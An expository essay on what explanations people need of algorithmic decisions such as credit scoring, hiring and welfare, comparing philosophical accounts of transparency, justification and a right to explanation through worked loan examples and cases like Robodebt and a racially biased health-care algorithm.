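# What information a person needs to understand an algorithmic decision and bear responsibility for it

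## Algorithmic decisions and the people they involve

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or that relies substantially on its output. Banks use such systems when deciding whom to lend to, employers when screening applications, judges when assessing whether a defendant can safely be released before trial, and governments when allocating welfare. The systems range from a one-page points table to neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, but the path from a person's data to a decision is much the same in all of them.

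### From data to decision

An algorithmic decision begins with input data, which are facts about the person, or at least what a record presents as facts. A model, which is a rule for turning inputs into a result, then produces an output such as a score, ranking, flag or recommendation. A decision rule attaches a consequence to the output. For example, a bank may lend only to people above a certain score. The rule may take effect automatically, or an employee may receive the output and decide whether to act on it.

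Imagine a bank that scores loan applicants with a formula simple enough to work out by hand:

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 3 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 40 × (recent missed payments)

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 620. One applicant earns 40 thousand a year, spends 12 thousand of it (30%) on existing debts, and has recently missed one payment. The applicant's score is 600 + 80 − 90 − 40 = 550, and the loan officer refuses the application.

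The loan refusal depends on both the applicant's score of 550 and the threshold, which somebody at the bank chose. With a threshold of 540, the same applicant would get the loan. Somebody also chose to count income, debt and missed payments, and to leave out other factors, such as savings.

In many modern systems, the weights come from machine learning, a family of methods in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model fits past examples. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes a loan-risk system of this sort, which correlates earlier applicants' income, age and home address with whether they repaid. The developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but not the resulting weights.

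*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses the example of Nora, a rejected job applicant, and divides the system behind her rejection into five stages, each with its own question. The questions are how large and inclusive the training data was, what difference the learning procedure made, how the finished model reaches its predictions, why the designers chose these measured features to represent Nora and not others, and which of those features the prediction depended on. Kasirzadeh observes that most techniques for explaining models address only how the model reaches its predictions or which features mattered. The loan applicant, for example, would learn that the missed payment lowered the score by 40 points, but not why it lowered it by 40 rather than 10.

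Real models are usually much harder to understand than the bank's formula. In the formula, a missed payment counts equally against every applicant, and extra income always helps. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that machine learning models often lack this regularity: they weigh relations among many variables at once, and their outputs can jump or change direction where a person would expect gradual change.

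Some scores are readable, though. In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria. The score ranges from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says consumers can add up the points themselves. According to PwC Legal, a person with no payment disruptions, such as defaults or collection proceedings, receives 264 points on that criterion. Someone who has settled a disruption receives 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score while a disruption remains unsettled.

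SCHUFA calls this the first completely transparent credit score in the world, but the bureau itself is less transparent than the score. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found SCHUFA runs other models alongside it, including a separate mortgage score. The German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected cases from advice centres in which people's scores fell markedly during the changeover with no apparent change in their behaviour. These people could recalculate their new score from the points table, but the table did not show why SCHUFA had stopped using the old one.

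### Who wants to know what

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The loan officer is the operator, who receives the output and decides whether to act on it. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. The developer is whoever built the system, which may be a team inside the bank or an outside firm. The wider public is subject to many such systems and relies on regulators, courts and journalists to examine them.

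Whether a system is understandable depends on who has to understand it, and *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) builds a model of roles around that point. In its loan scenario, the customer-facing employee reads the output but "simply communicates the decision", because senior staff have already settled what follows from it. How much a loan officer decides therefore varies from bank to bank. An officer who may overrule the score is an operator in the full sense, while one who may not is closer to a messenger for a decision made in advance by whoever set the threshold.

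Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed recent job applicants and found that they wanted to know why they had failed and how to improve, and thought the employer had an obligation to explain. Tomsett and colleagues add that people affected by a decision may also want to challenge it, for example as discriminatory. None of this requires the system's code. Zednik argues that an applicant needs to know about real-world facts such as income and debts, not the variables that represent them inside the system.

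An operator first needs to know what the system's output means. In Zednik's example, the system returns a risk value of 0.794, which is useless to a bank employee who does not know that it signals a relatively high risk. The employee also has to judge how far to trust the number. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes similar needs in medicine, where a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient.

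Developers need the internal variables, which other people can ignore, to find faults and improve performance. A deployer needs to know whether the system works well enough, and lawfully enough, for the organisation to take responsibility for it. Many deployers cannot easily find this out because they bought the system from a supplier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 2026 survey found that 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important came from outside suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on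 the supplier's assurances. These figures are weak evidence about credit scoring in particular, because they are self-reported by about 100 firms and cover AI in finance generally. But a bank that cannot examine how its own system works can explain little about it to its loan officers, and even less to its customers.

The public needs explanations for a different reason. Lazar argues that people who use computational systems to govern others must be able to explain their decisions to the community, so that its members can tell whether those in power govern them legitimately. Some of what the public needs to know would not show up in any individual case. In one of Zednik's examples, a loan model learns to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. A single refused applicant might never suspect this, but an examiner comparing many applications could find the pattern.

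The people involved in an algorithmic decision can have conflicting interests, so one document explaining it is unlikely to satisfy everyone. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants who understand the system well enough to game it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formality that regulators and auditors require with the simplicity that end users prefer.

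### Opacity and its sources

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Zednik adopts, calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to explaining what it does. The bank's formula is transparent to the developer who wrote it but opaque to an applicant who has never seen it. The time matters because developers update models, and after an update, an operator's knowledge of how the system behaves may be out of date. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity".

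Opacity can come from secrecy. Lazar cites COMPAS, a tool that informs pretrial detention decisions in the United States, whose owner, Northpointe, keeps its workings secret. Opacity can also come from complexity, when a system has so many parts, or has learned such intricate patterns, that even experts with full access cannot follow it. Finally, a person may have the information but lack the training to understand it.

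The bank in the loan example could make its decision opaque in each of these ways. It could refuse to publish its formula, give the applicant only the source code, or replace the formula with a large neural network, a model made of many simple connected units whose joint behaviour is hard to trace. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or translation helps people who lack training, but neither does much about complexity.

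In practice, the sources of opacity overlap. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) describes how Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was both proprietary and complex, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues the city had fired, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

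### Three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) asks what experts can still fail to see when nobody is hiding anything from them, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that links inputs to outputs, which anyone with the bank's formula has. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, which it can do wrongly even when the rule is sound. Suppose the formula expects debt payments as a percentage, 30, but the program stores them as a fraction, 0.30. The applicant then loses 0.9 points for debt instead of 90, scores 639.1, and gets the loan. Someone who had read only the formula would not notice the error. Experts can miss such errors too. Creel reports that scientists on a cosmology project compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that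 their field hadn't known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. A second applicant with an income of 50 thousand, debt payments of 20% and no missed payments should score 640. If the applicant's file wrongly contains a stranger's missed payment, the score is 600 and the bank refuses. The formula and code are both correct, so only someone who inspects the input data will catch the mistake. Faults in the data can also be systematic. Creel discusses scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend partly from the number of earlier arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the score reproduces that bias, and inspecting the algorithm or its code will not reveal it.

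Having one of these kinds of knowledge does not guarantee having another. Creel notes that a person who has the weights and input of a small neural network can trace every unit's response and predict the final classification, yet still be unable to state the general rule the network uses to sort cases. Because these kinds of knowledge are separate, people can ask for what they need. A refused applicant has most to gain from seeing the rule and the file, which could reveal a harsh weight or a false entry, and can usually leave the code to an auditor.

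### Causes, motives and good reasons

Explaining why a decision came out as it did takes more than knowing how the system works, and there are different kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh distinguishes explanations based on causes, which brought the decision about; on motivating reasons, which are the considerations the decision-maker acted on; and on normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of the decision. In the loan case, the causal explanation is that the formula deducted 90 points for debt and 40 for the missed payment, which brought the total below 620. The officer's motivating reason might be that a score of 550 suggested a likely default. A normative reason would be that this applicant would struggle to repay, if that is true.

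The cause of a decision, the motive behind it and its justification can differ. An officer may act on a poor reason when a good one was available, and a bank may state the exact cause of a refusal without showing that the refusal was right. Motives are harder to identify when no officer is involved. A computer system presumably has no mental states, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes, so it is unclear whether it can have reasons of its own, although the people who chose its formula and threshold certainly had reasons.

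In the hypothetical bank, the officer and the applicant can both see the score of 550, but the officer is responsible for the refusal, which affects the applicant. What must the bank tell the applicant, and what must the officer understand about the system before acting on its score?

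## Justification: the reasons that make a decision right

The bank could give its refused applicant a justification, meaning the reasons that make the refusal right. For example, the applicant's low chance of repaying can be a good reason to refuse, even if the formula never used it. Some philosophers argue that people who ask how an algorithm works really want a justification, and that once they have one, they have no further use for the algorithm's inner workings.

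### Good reasons and actual reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference between motivating and normative reasons with a story about John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. When the donation van visits his university, John gives blood for the first time because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains why he donates. But he also knows that a doctor could test him just as effectively without putting anyone else at risk. On balance, the normative reasons are against donating.

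Appeal courts work mostly with normative reasons. An American appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not investigate whether the trial judge privately favours the police. Babic and colleagues want people to assess algorithmic decisions in the same way. They allow for extreme exceptions, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. This exception may matter more than they suggest, because a bank whose model marks down one racial group can still give sound reasons in its refusal letter, just as a bribed judge can in an opinion.

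A justification also has to be given to someone. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, distinguish three senses of the word. Epistemic justification concerns whether a belief is reliable or well supported by evidence. Normative justification concerns whether a decision meets the relevant standards. Interpersonal justification means explaining to another person why the considerations in favour of a decision really do favour it. They imagine a doctor who tells a patient they have treated for thirty years, in effect, "trust me, I know what you care about". The doctor happens to be right that the treatment suits the patient, and the patient has good grounds for believing so. But the doctor has still made a choice that belonged to the patient, who cannot see how the treatment fits their own values.

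In 2026, Muralidharan and Savulescu extended their point beyond medicine with the case of a parole hearing. Suppose a psychiatrist who predicts reoffending very accurately advises against release. The psychiatrist's track record gives everyone reason to believe the prediction, but the prisoner and the prisoner's family will want to know how the prisoner could still be dangerous. If the board grants parole, the public will want to know how the prisoner could no longer be dangerous. In both cases people are asking for the facts that make the decision correct, and evidence that it is probably correct does not supply them.

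### The case for justification over transparency

Muralidharan and Savulescu develop their view through a hypothetical system they call Justifiable AI, which has two parts. The first is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and it produces a recommendation. The second, a model trained on the relevant subject matter, including moral philosophy, generates an argument for that recommendation. The argument does not describe how the first model reached its result. A person then reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, mentions similar software that already exists for images, which identifies a bird as a western grebe and then justifies the identification.

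The 2024 paper shows why a bare recommendation is not enough. Alice has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but an algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health) recommends palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure the disease. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause more suffering than Alice would accept, or that she would die before the birth even with it. Or its goal may not match hers. Neither Alice nor her doctor can tell which explanation is right, so they don't know whether to follow the recommendation.

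The 2026 version is about whether transparency would help. Dave also has late-stage cancer, and chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but with mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. He comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy, but the system recommends palliative care. If the system is transparent, Susan and Dave learn that his ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, which is true but might lead Dave to reject the option that suits him best. If the system is justifiable, they learn that chemotherapy would take away something he values more than extra time. Susan had typed Dave's background into his notes herself but overlooked its importance.

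A good track record is also of limited use to Susan. Her disagreement with the system suggests that it is wrong if she has reasoned correctly, but it is probably right if she has missed something. She checks her reasoning and finds no mistake, as she would in either case. Knowing that the system is usually right is not enough for her to work out which case she is in, but a reminder about food would be.

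Muralidharan and Savulescu generalize from cases like this. They argue that people value transparency as a means to four things: fair procedures, the ability to plan, the power to challenge decisions, and grounds for trust. Each of these, they say, depends on whether and why a decision is correct, not on how the system reached it. They conclude that justifiability serves all four aims at least as well as transparency does, and that a justifiable system does not have to be transparent.

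Fairness is the hardest of the four for Muralidharan and Savulescu. They imagine a bank that refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720. For white applicants in the same position, the bank's threshold is typically around 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each individual justification looks sound and the bias stays hidden. They propose auditing the justifications for consistency, and doubt that inspecting the model would work as well. Where past injustice has left racial groups with different wealth and savings, even an accurate prediction of repayment will draw on race or on stand-ins for it, such as an address. They consider such a prediction procedurally fair because it gives the same treatment to people who are equally likely to repay, but they concede that the resulting loans may be unfair in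 substance.

Muralidharan and Savulescu extend the point to a banker who consistently refuses everyone who scores below 700. The banker's software has a hidden threshold of 710 for Indian applicants, but by chance no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu consider the lending procedure fair because the banker makes the same decisions for the same reasons as a banker without software would. If an Indian applicant scored 705, they expect the banker would notice the anomaly and grant the loan. Fairness then depends on the banker noticing, and someone who had inspected the software could have removed the fault before that applicant arrived.

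They reason the same way about planning and challenge. Sam gains little from learning that a model penalises him for his race, which he cannot change, but he can act on the reasonable standards a conscientious banker will use to judge him. The use of Dave's ethnicity in a calculation does not in itself give him grounds for complaint, as long as the recommendation is right for him. On trust, they argue that transparency does not make a system more reliable, but that justifications can make the decisions based on it more reliable, because an argument for a wrong recommendation must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may catch.

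All of this assumes that the operator reads the justification and is free to disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu include this condition in their definition of algorithmic decision-making, which covers only recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Their argument is therefore much weaker for a bank where the officer merely passes on the score. If the threshold alone decides, Sam needs the software's actual criteria to work out how to meet it, and a reasonable-sounding justification does not provide them.

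### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Knowing a formula can settle some questions about a decision but not others, as a real case shows. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affects millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

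The bias arose because the algorithm predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them at the same level of illness. Of two equally ill patients, one might cost $8,000 a year and the other only $5,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A program that admits everyone with predicted costs above $6,000 would take the first and leave out the second, even if it predicted both costs perfectly.

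Muralidharan and Savulescu use the case to show how little transparency achieves. The researchers could learn how the algorithm calculated expected costs, but judging whether its decisions were right also required asking what extra help is for. If it should go to those in greatest need, the algorithm wrongly passed over Black patients. If it should go to those who would benefit most, Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest, expected cost might be a fair stand-in, because Black patients use less care than equally sick white patients even when insured. This is doubtful. If people use less care because they have trouble getting it, their low spending is poor evidence that they would benefit little from more.

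The case also supports transparency more than Muralidharan and Savulescu allow. If the researchers hadn't known that the algorithm predicted costs, they could have measured the disparity but would have struggled to explain or fix it. Even measuring it required medical records as well as scores. A justification written for an individual patient, perhaps saying that the patient's expected needs were modest, would have sounded reasonable but been false. To find and correct the fault, people needed to know what the algorithm predicted, how it affected different groups and what purpose it was supposed to serve.

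### Rationalisation, reliability and bad arguments

One objection to Justifiable AI is that it produces rationalisations, because its second model searches for reasons only after the first has made its recommendation. Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that it does, but deny that this is a defect. They argue that if a patient's love of food is a good reason for palliative care, it is a good reason regardless of when someone thinks of it.

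Babic and colleagues add that common explanation tools also rationalise decisions, although they are supposed to show what drove them. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a single case. If a black box rejects Steve's loan application, for example, the linear model gives the same result for him, and Steve is told that a higher income would have got him the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, the tool would produce a different linear model, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Steve is getting an approximation that may not hold for anyone else, though he thinks he is learning what drove the decision.

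But Babic and colleagues do not want machines to write justifications. They doubt that facts in training data can determine which ethical principle should take priority, and they warn against treating majority opinion as the answer, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it. Savulescu co-wrote both 2026 papers, so even the defenders of justification have not settled whether people or machines should provide it. The caution seems sensible in a case like Obermeyer's, where the central question was whether a health system should allocate help by need or by benefit. A model can set out the arguments on each side, but the people running the program have to make the choice and take responsibility for it.

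Another objection is that reliability makes justifications unnecessary. The philosopher Juan Durán argues that users are entitled to believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable enough, even if nobody can follow its workings. Medicine offers some support for this, since doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. But Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, accept that justified belief in an output does not by itself justify what a physician does with it. For example, a physician with a perfectly reliable forecast of a patient's death must still decide whether to tell the patient.

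Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a sharper version of the objection. Suppose algorithm A is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while algorithm B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each answer. According to the objection, one should surely follow A when the two disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that it depends on B's argument, which may reveal a decisive fact that A has missed in that case.

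The reply is correct in principle, but it requires B's arguments to convince readers far more often when B is right than when B is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the two algorithms make their errors independently. They disagree either when A is right and B is wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, or when B is right and A is wrong, with probability 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. When they disagree, the odds in favour of A are therefore about 25 to 1 before anyone reads B's argument. A convincing argument from B overturns these odds only if such arguments are at least 25 times as common when B is right as when B is wrong. If B's arguments convince readers in 90% of the cases where B is right, they must convince them in fewer than 4% of the cases where B is wrong.

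The last objection is that people are fairly easy to fool. A system that always produces an argument will also produce one for its mistakes, and a fluent argument may persuade someone who would otherwise have been cautious. Muralidharan and Savulescu give three replies. First, genuine justifications still have force even if bogus ones are a danger. Second, developers can make the underlying system as reliable as possible, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Third, people are better at spotting errors in someone else's reasoning than at constructing sound reasoning from scratch, which is why academic journals rely on peer review. The first reply doesn't reduce the practical problem, and the second would reduce it for any system, justifiable or not. The third is a claim about human psychology, and the example of peer review may not carry over to loan officers, most of whom have less time and expertise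 than peer reviewers.

### Answering to the public

A patient can often judge a justification from the facts of their own case, but a person competing with others cannot. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. The first 50 are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. His own file can't show whether his position is justifiable, because that depends on who is ahead of him and why. These are facts about the whole system, in which other people also have an interest.

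Lazar wants those in power to explain their decisions primarily to the community, rather than to the person a decision is about. Power over other people is in tension with their freedom and equality, so those who hold it must pursue good ends, use it in the right way by following known rules that treat like cases alike, and have the right to use it at all. In a democracy, that right comes from the people's authorisation. People cannot meaningfully authorise power they have no means of checking, and Lazar judges whether they can check it by what a reasonably competent citizen could find out.

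Lazar illustrates the last step with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. The resident has no way to verify that this person is a constable, so in Lazar's view the town's attempt to give the constable authority has failed.

This leads Lazar to reject "mere justification", his term for an account of why an act was permissible that leaves out how and why it occurred. Citizens would still have reason to object to a wise and kind dictator who could offer excellent justifications. Lazar also points out that explanations may matter most when a decision was wrong and therefore has no sound justification. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed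 that it averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. Looking for good reasons for each debt would have been the wrong inquiry.

Lazar concludes that officials must be able to give an account of their decisions when the public calls for one, but need not explain every decision to everyone. Where disclosure would let people game a system, officials can give the account to elected representatives instead. The public needs to know which rules and evidence the system used, how robust its results are, and who was responsible, but does not need a technical description of the model. The argument is strongest for governments. Lazar extends it to companies that govern people in practice, such as large online platforms, but it is weaker for a small lender with many competitors.

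Philosophers disagree about what sort of reasons should satisfy the public. In the tradition of public reason, which goes back to John Rawls, those who exercise power should rely on reasons that no member of the community could reasonably reject. Reuben Binns has applied this idea to algorithms. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that it makes citizens passive recipients of justifications, because it tests those justifications against an idealised consensus rather than what actual citizens think. Pamuk would let officials give partisan and controversial reasons, provided that the public can question the officials and impose sanctions on them. Lazar takes a similar position, and thinks that having the reasons on the public record probably matters more than whether anyone could reasonably reject them.

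Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials could justify: the decision in an individual case, the rule behind it, the choice of what the system should optimise, how its developers trained it to do so and how well they did it, and its effects on society. Most proposals for explaining algorithms concentrate on the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, an approach the paper calls system-level justification, because ordinary people can understand and dispute these without following the model's calculations.

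Britain's use of an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how explaining an algorithm's purposes can help the public judge it. After the government cancelled the A-level exams, the algorithm predicted grades from each school's past results and the ranking of its pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Telling a student that a higher class ranking would have helped would not have revealed this problem. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, which let the public connect those choices to the students they harmed. Protests followed, and two senior officials lost their posts. Pamuk argues that the algorithm met Lazar's conditions, since it had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate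 on any legally protected ground. The public objected that it favoured private schools, which is a political judgment about fairness.

Openness without this kind of justification can leave the public no better off. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published the model's methods and much of the data, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers using this material have disagreed about whether the model is biased. According to Pamuk, county officials have never publicly defended the value judgments behind the model to the families most affected.

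### Design publicity

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) specifies what an organisation would have to publish for people to judge whether its system is justified. The paper calls this design publicity and divides it into four parts. Value transparency means stating the system's goals and the moral limits on pursuing them. Translation transparency means stating how the developers turned those goals into something measurable. Performance transparency means reporting how well the system achieves its goals and how the developers tested it. Consistency transparency means showing that the organisation applies the same rules to everyone and announces any changes.

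Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goals are security, fairness and little disruption for spectators. In translating these goals into an algorithm, the vendor might treat turning away an innocent spectator as being as bad as admitting a terrorist, and might define fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups. Once the vendor publishes these choices, a security expert can object that admitting a terrorist is far worse, and others can question the definition of fairness or point to racial bias in the database of suspects. The health-care algorithm's flaw was in this translation, which turned "help the sickest patients" into "find the most expensive patients". Publishing that choice would have let people question it without examining the model.

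Loi and colleagues also argue that a decision can be justified even when it rests on a wrong prediction. Suppose that of every 100 loan applicants who score below 620, 60 would default and 40 would repay. A bank that refuses all 100 misjudges 40 of them and cannot tell which. On Loi and colleagues' view, which draws on Rawls's account of procedural justice, all 100 refusals are justified if the system's design is justified and the bank applies it consistently. An exception for one applicant would be unfair to the others, and an exception for everyone who asked would defeat the system's purpose.

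This is a good defence of having a threshold, but it may not satisfy the applicant. Muralidharan and Savulescu complain that design publicity shows that a system is reliable and consistent without giving reasons for the particular decision, much as the parole board did when it pointed to the psychiatrist's record. The two accounts seem to suit different audiences. A citizen deciding whether banks should use such a system needs to know its goals and error rates. The applicant also wants to know which facts about their own finances make the refusal reasonable, and whether those facts are true.

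Babic and colleagues think that whether people should be able to demand a justification depends on the decision. They see no sense in requiring one for each prediction of a high-speed trading algorithm. They think the case is strongest when a decision is sensitive or distributes something scarce, such as medical care, and that people might then claim a justification as a right. For decisions in between, they suggest that organisations provide one only to people who apply for it.

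## A right to know

A good reason to give someone information does not always give them a right to it. A bank might explain its loan refusals because customers like explanations, and stop once providing them becomes expensive. If the applicant has a right to an explanation, the bank owes one even when it would prefer to stay silent. Philosophers and lawyers, following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, call this a claim right and contrast it with a liberty, such as the applicant's freedom to ask, which does not oblige the bank to answer.

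### The conditions for a right

Much of the debate starts from Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation*. Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that rights limit decision-makers' discretion because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. These limits burden the people they bind, so they need a defence. A limit must protect a weighty, widely shared interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. Its burden must be tolerable, which for Vredenburgh means that nobody could reasonably reject it. A claim right also needs someone with a duty to meet it, in this case the people who make decisions in hierarchical institutions that others cannot avoid.

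An opponent can dispute any of these conditions separately. For example, someone might agree that refused applicants have a serious interest in information but deny that they have a right to it, because regular audits would protect them better or because explanations would cost too much.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in an institution's rules, plan one's life around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, so he cannot show he is innocent, and he could not have avoided arrest by obeying rules he did not know.

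These abilities support one another. A person who hopes for a mortgage in five years may start paying off debts now, but this makes sense only if they expect the bank to apply its rules consistently and correct its errors.

The interest is weighty because the people at the top of a hierarchy make rules and impose penalties, but knowledge is scattered, so they may not know how a rule affects those below them. Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that coerce people or control goods they can hardly do without, so a chess club can keep its obscure membership rules. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law, and competition for jobs is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what employers want.

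Bureaucracies threatened this interest long before computers did, and Vredenburgh's right applies to them too, but algorithms make the threat more vivid. In 2009, Washington set out to improve schools where only 8% of eighth graders performed at grade level in mathematics, and it then introduced its teacher-evaluation model. The aim was reasonable, but a teacher who did not know how the model worked could not contest a wrong score, work out how to improve their score, or tell the city that the model was measuring the wrong thing.

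### What decision-makers would have to explain

To have a say or hold someone to account, people need what Vredenburgh calls a rule-based normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the American communications regulator asked the public to comment on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. Vredenburgh imagines the regulator asking only whether providers should treat all data equally. Many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it. A notice that sets out the proposed rule and the reasons for it gives them a starting point for their comments.

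To plan, people need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rule with generalisations about what leads to the results it rewards. The bank might say that people who spend less than a fifth of their income on debts usually repay their loans. This describes how borrowers behave, not how the software arrived at 550. The applicant also needs the rule, because the bank may reward only some of the ways to become a safer borrower. The bank's formula doesn't include savings, so an applicant who saved money instead of paying off debts would gain no points.

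Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why evidence of wrongdoing is not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included personality tests. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

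Nobody explained the rejections to Behm, but his father, a lawyer, still managed to complain. Audits can supply evidence for complaints more cheaply than explanations can, but Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations too. An applicant like Behm whose father was not a lawyer would know that they had scored "red", but not why employers cared about the test or whether those reasons were any good. Likewise, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score may not realise that the employer treated it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

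Behm's case shows that a bare test result is of little use to a layperson, but not that an explanation would be enough. Others in Behm's situation lack a lawyer as well as an explanation, and someone who reads that a test "predicts reliability" may still not suspect discrimination. Behm's story best supports the part of Vredenburgh's full proposal that includes free expert help.

### Keeping the cost tolerable

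A short, general explanation takes little work to produce but may not help the person who receives it. Explanations tailored to each person would help more, but decision-makers would have to collect extra data, document every detail and write thousands of individual accounts.

Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, which gives people functional transparency in Creel's sense, and would provide free experts to help people use that description. If a model is too complex to describe, its developers can build a simpler one with explicit rules and test whether the two agree on new cases. The bank could then use the complex model to decide and the simple one to explain. Vredenburgh concedes that for some systems the simple rules will be somewhat inaccurate.

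Australia's Robodebt notices show how useful it can be to know a general rule. The notices were based on income averaged over the year, but many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone who earns nothing, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. A seasonal worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. The worker correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500 for the fortnights without work. But the annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, at which the benefit is zero. The worker then receives a demand to repay the whole $6,500.

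Vredenburgh writes that the algorithm divides annual income by 24, but a year contains 26 fortnights, so this would overstate even a steady worker's fortnightly income by about 8%. The argument is the same with either number. Once claimants know that the system averages their income, they can see the mistake and use payslips to dispute it. Vredenburgh reports that campaigns publicising the method have helped people correct mistakes without learning anything more about their own notices.

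This worked because the fault was in the rule. To catch errors in their files, people also need access to their own data, which a high-level description of the rules does not give them.

The experts in Vredenburgh's proposal would resemble caseworkers. When Indiana piloted automated decisions about welfare eligibility, claimants received denial notices citing "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Experts who see many cases can also notice patterns that no claimant could. For example, American regulators treat hiring members of a protected group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group as a warning sign. An employer that hires half of its male applicants but only 35% of its female applicants has a ratio of 70%. No rejected woman could have calculated this from her own case, but once someone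 calculates it, the employer has to justify its procedure.

How much decision-makers owe depends on the stakes, and Vredenburgh's right does not apply when they are low. When the stakes are high and the institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, the right rules out systems so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. For high-stakes benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough, and the free expert could sometimes be a computer system. Vredenburgh also warns that explanations achieve little without an appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to reduce people's need for explanations. For instance, if there are many routes to a good job, it matters less that one employer's criteria are obscure.

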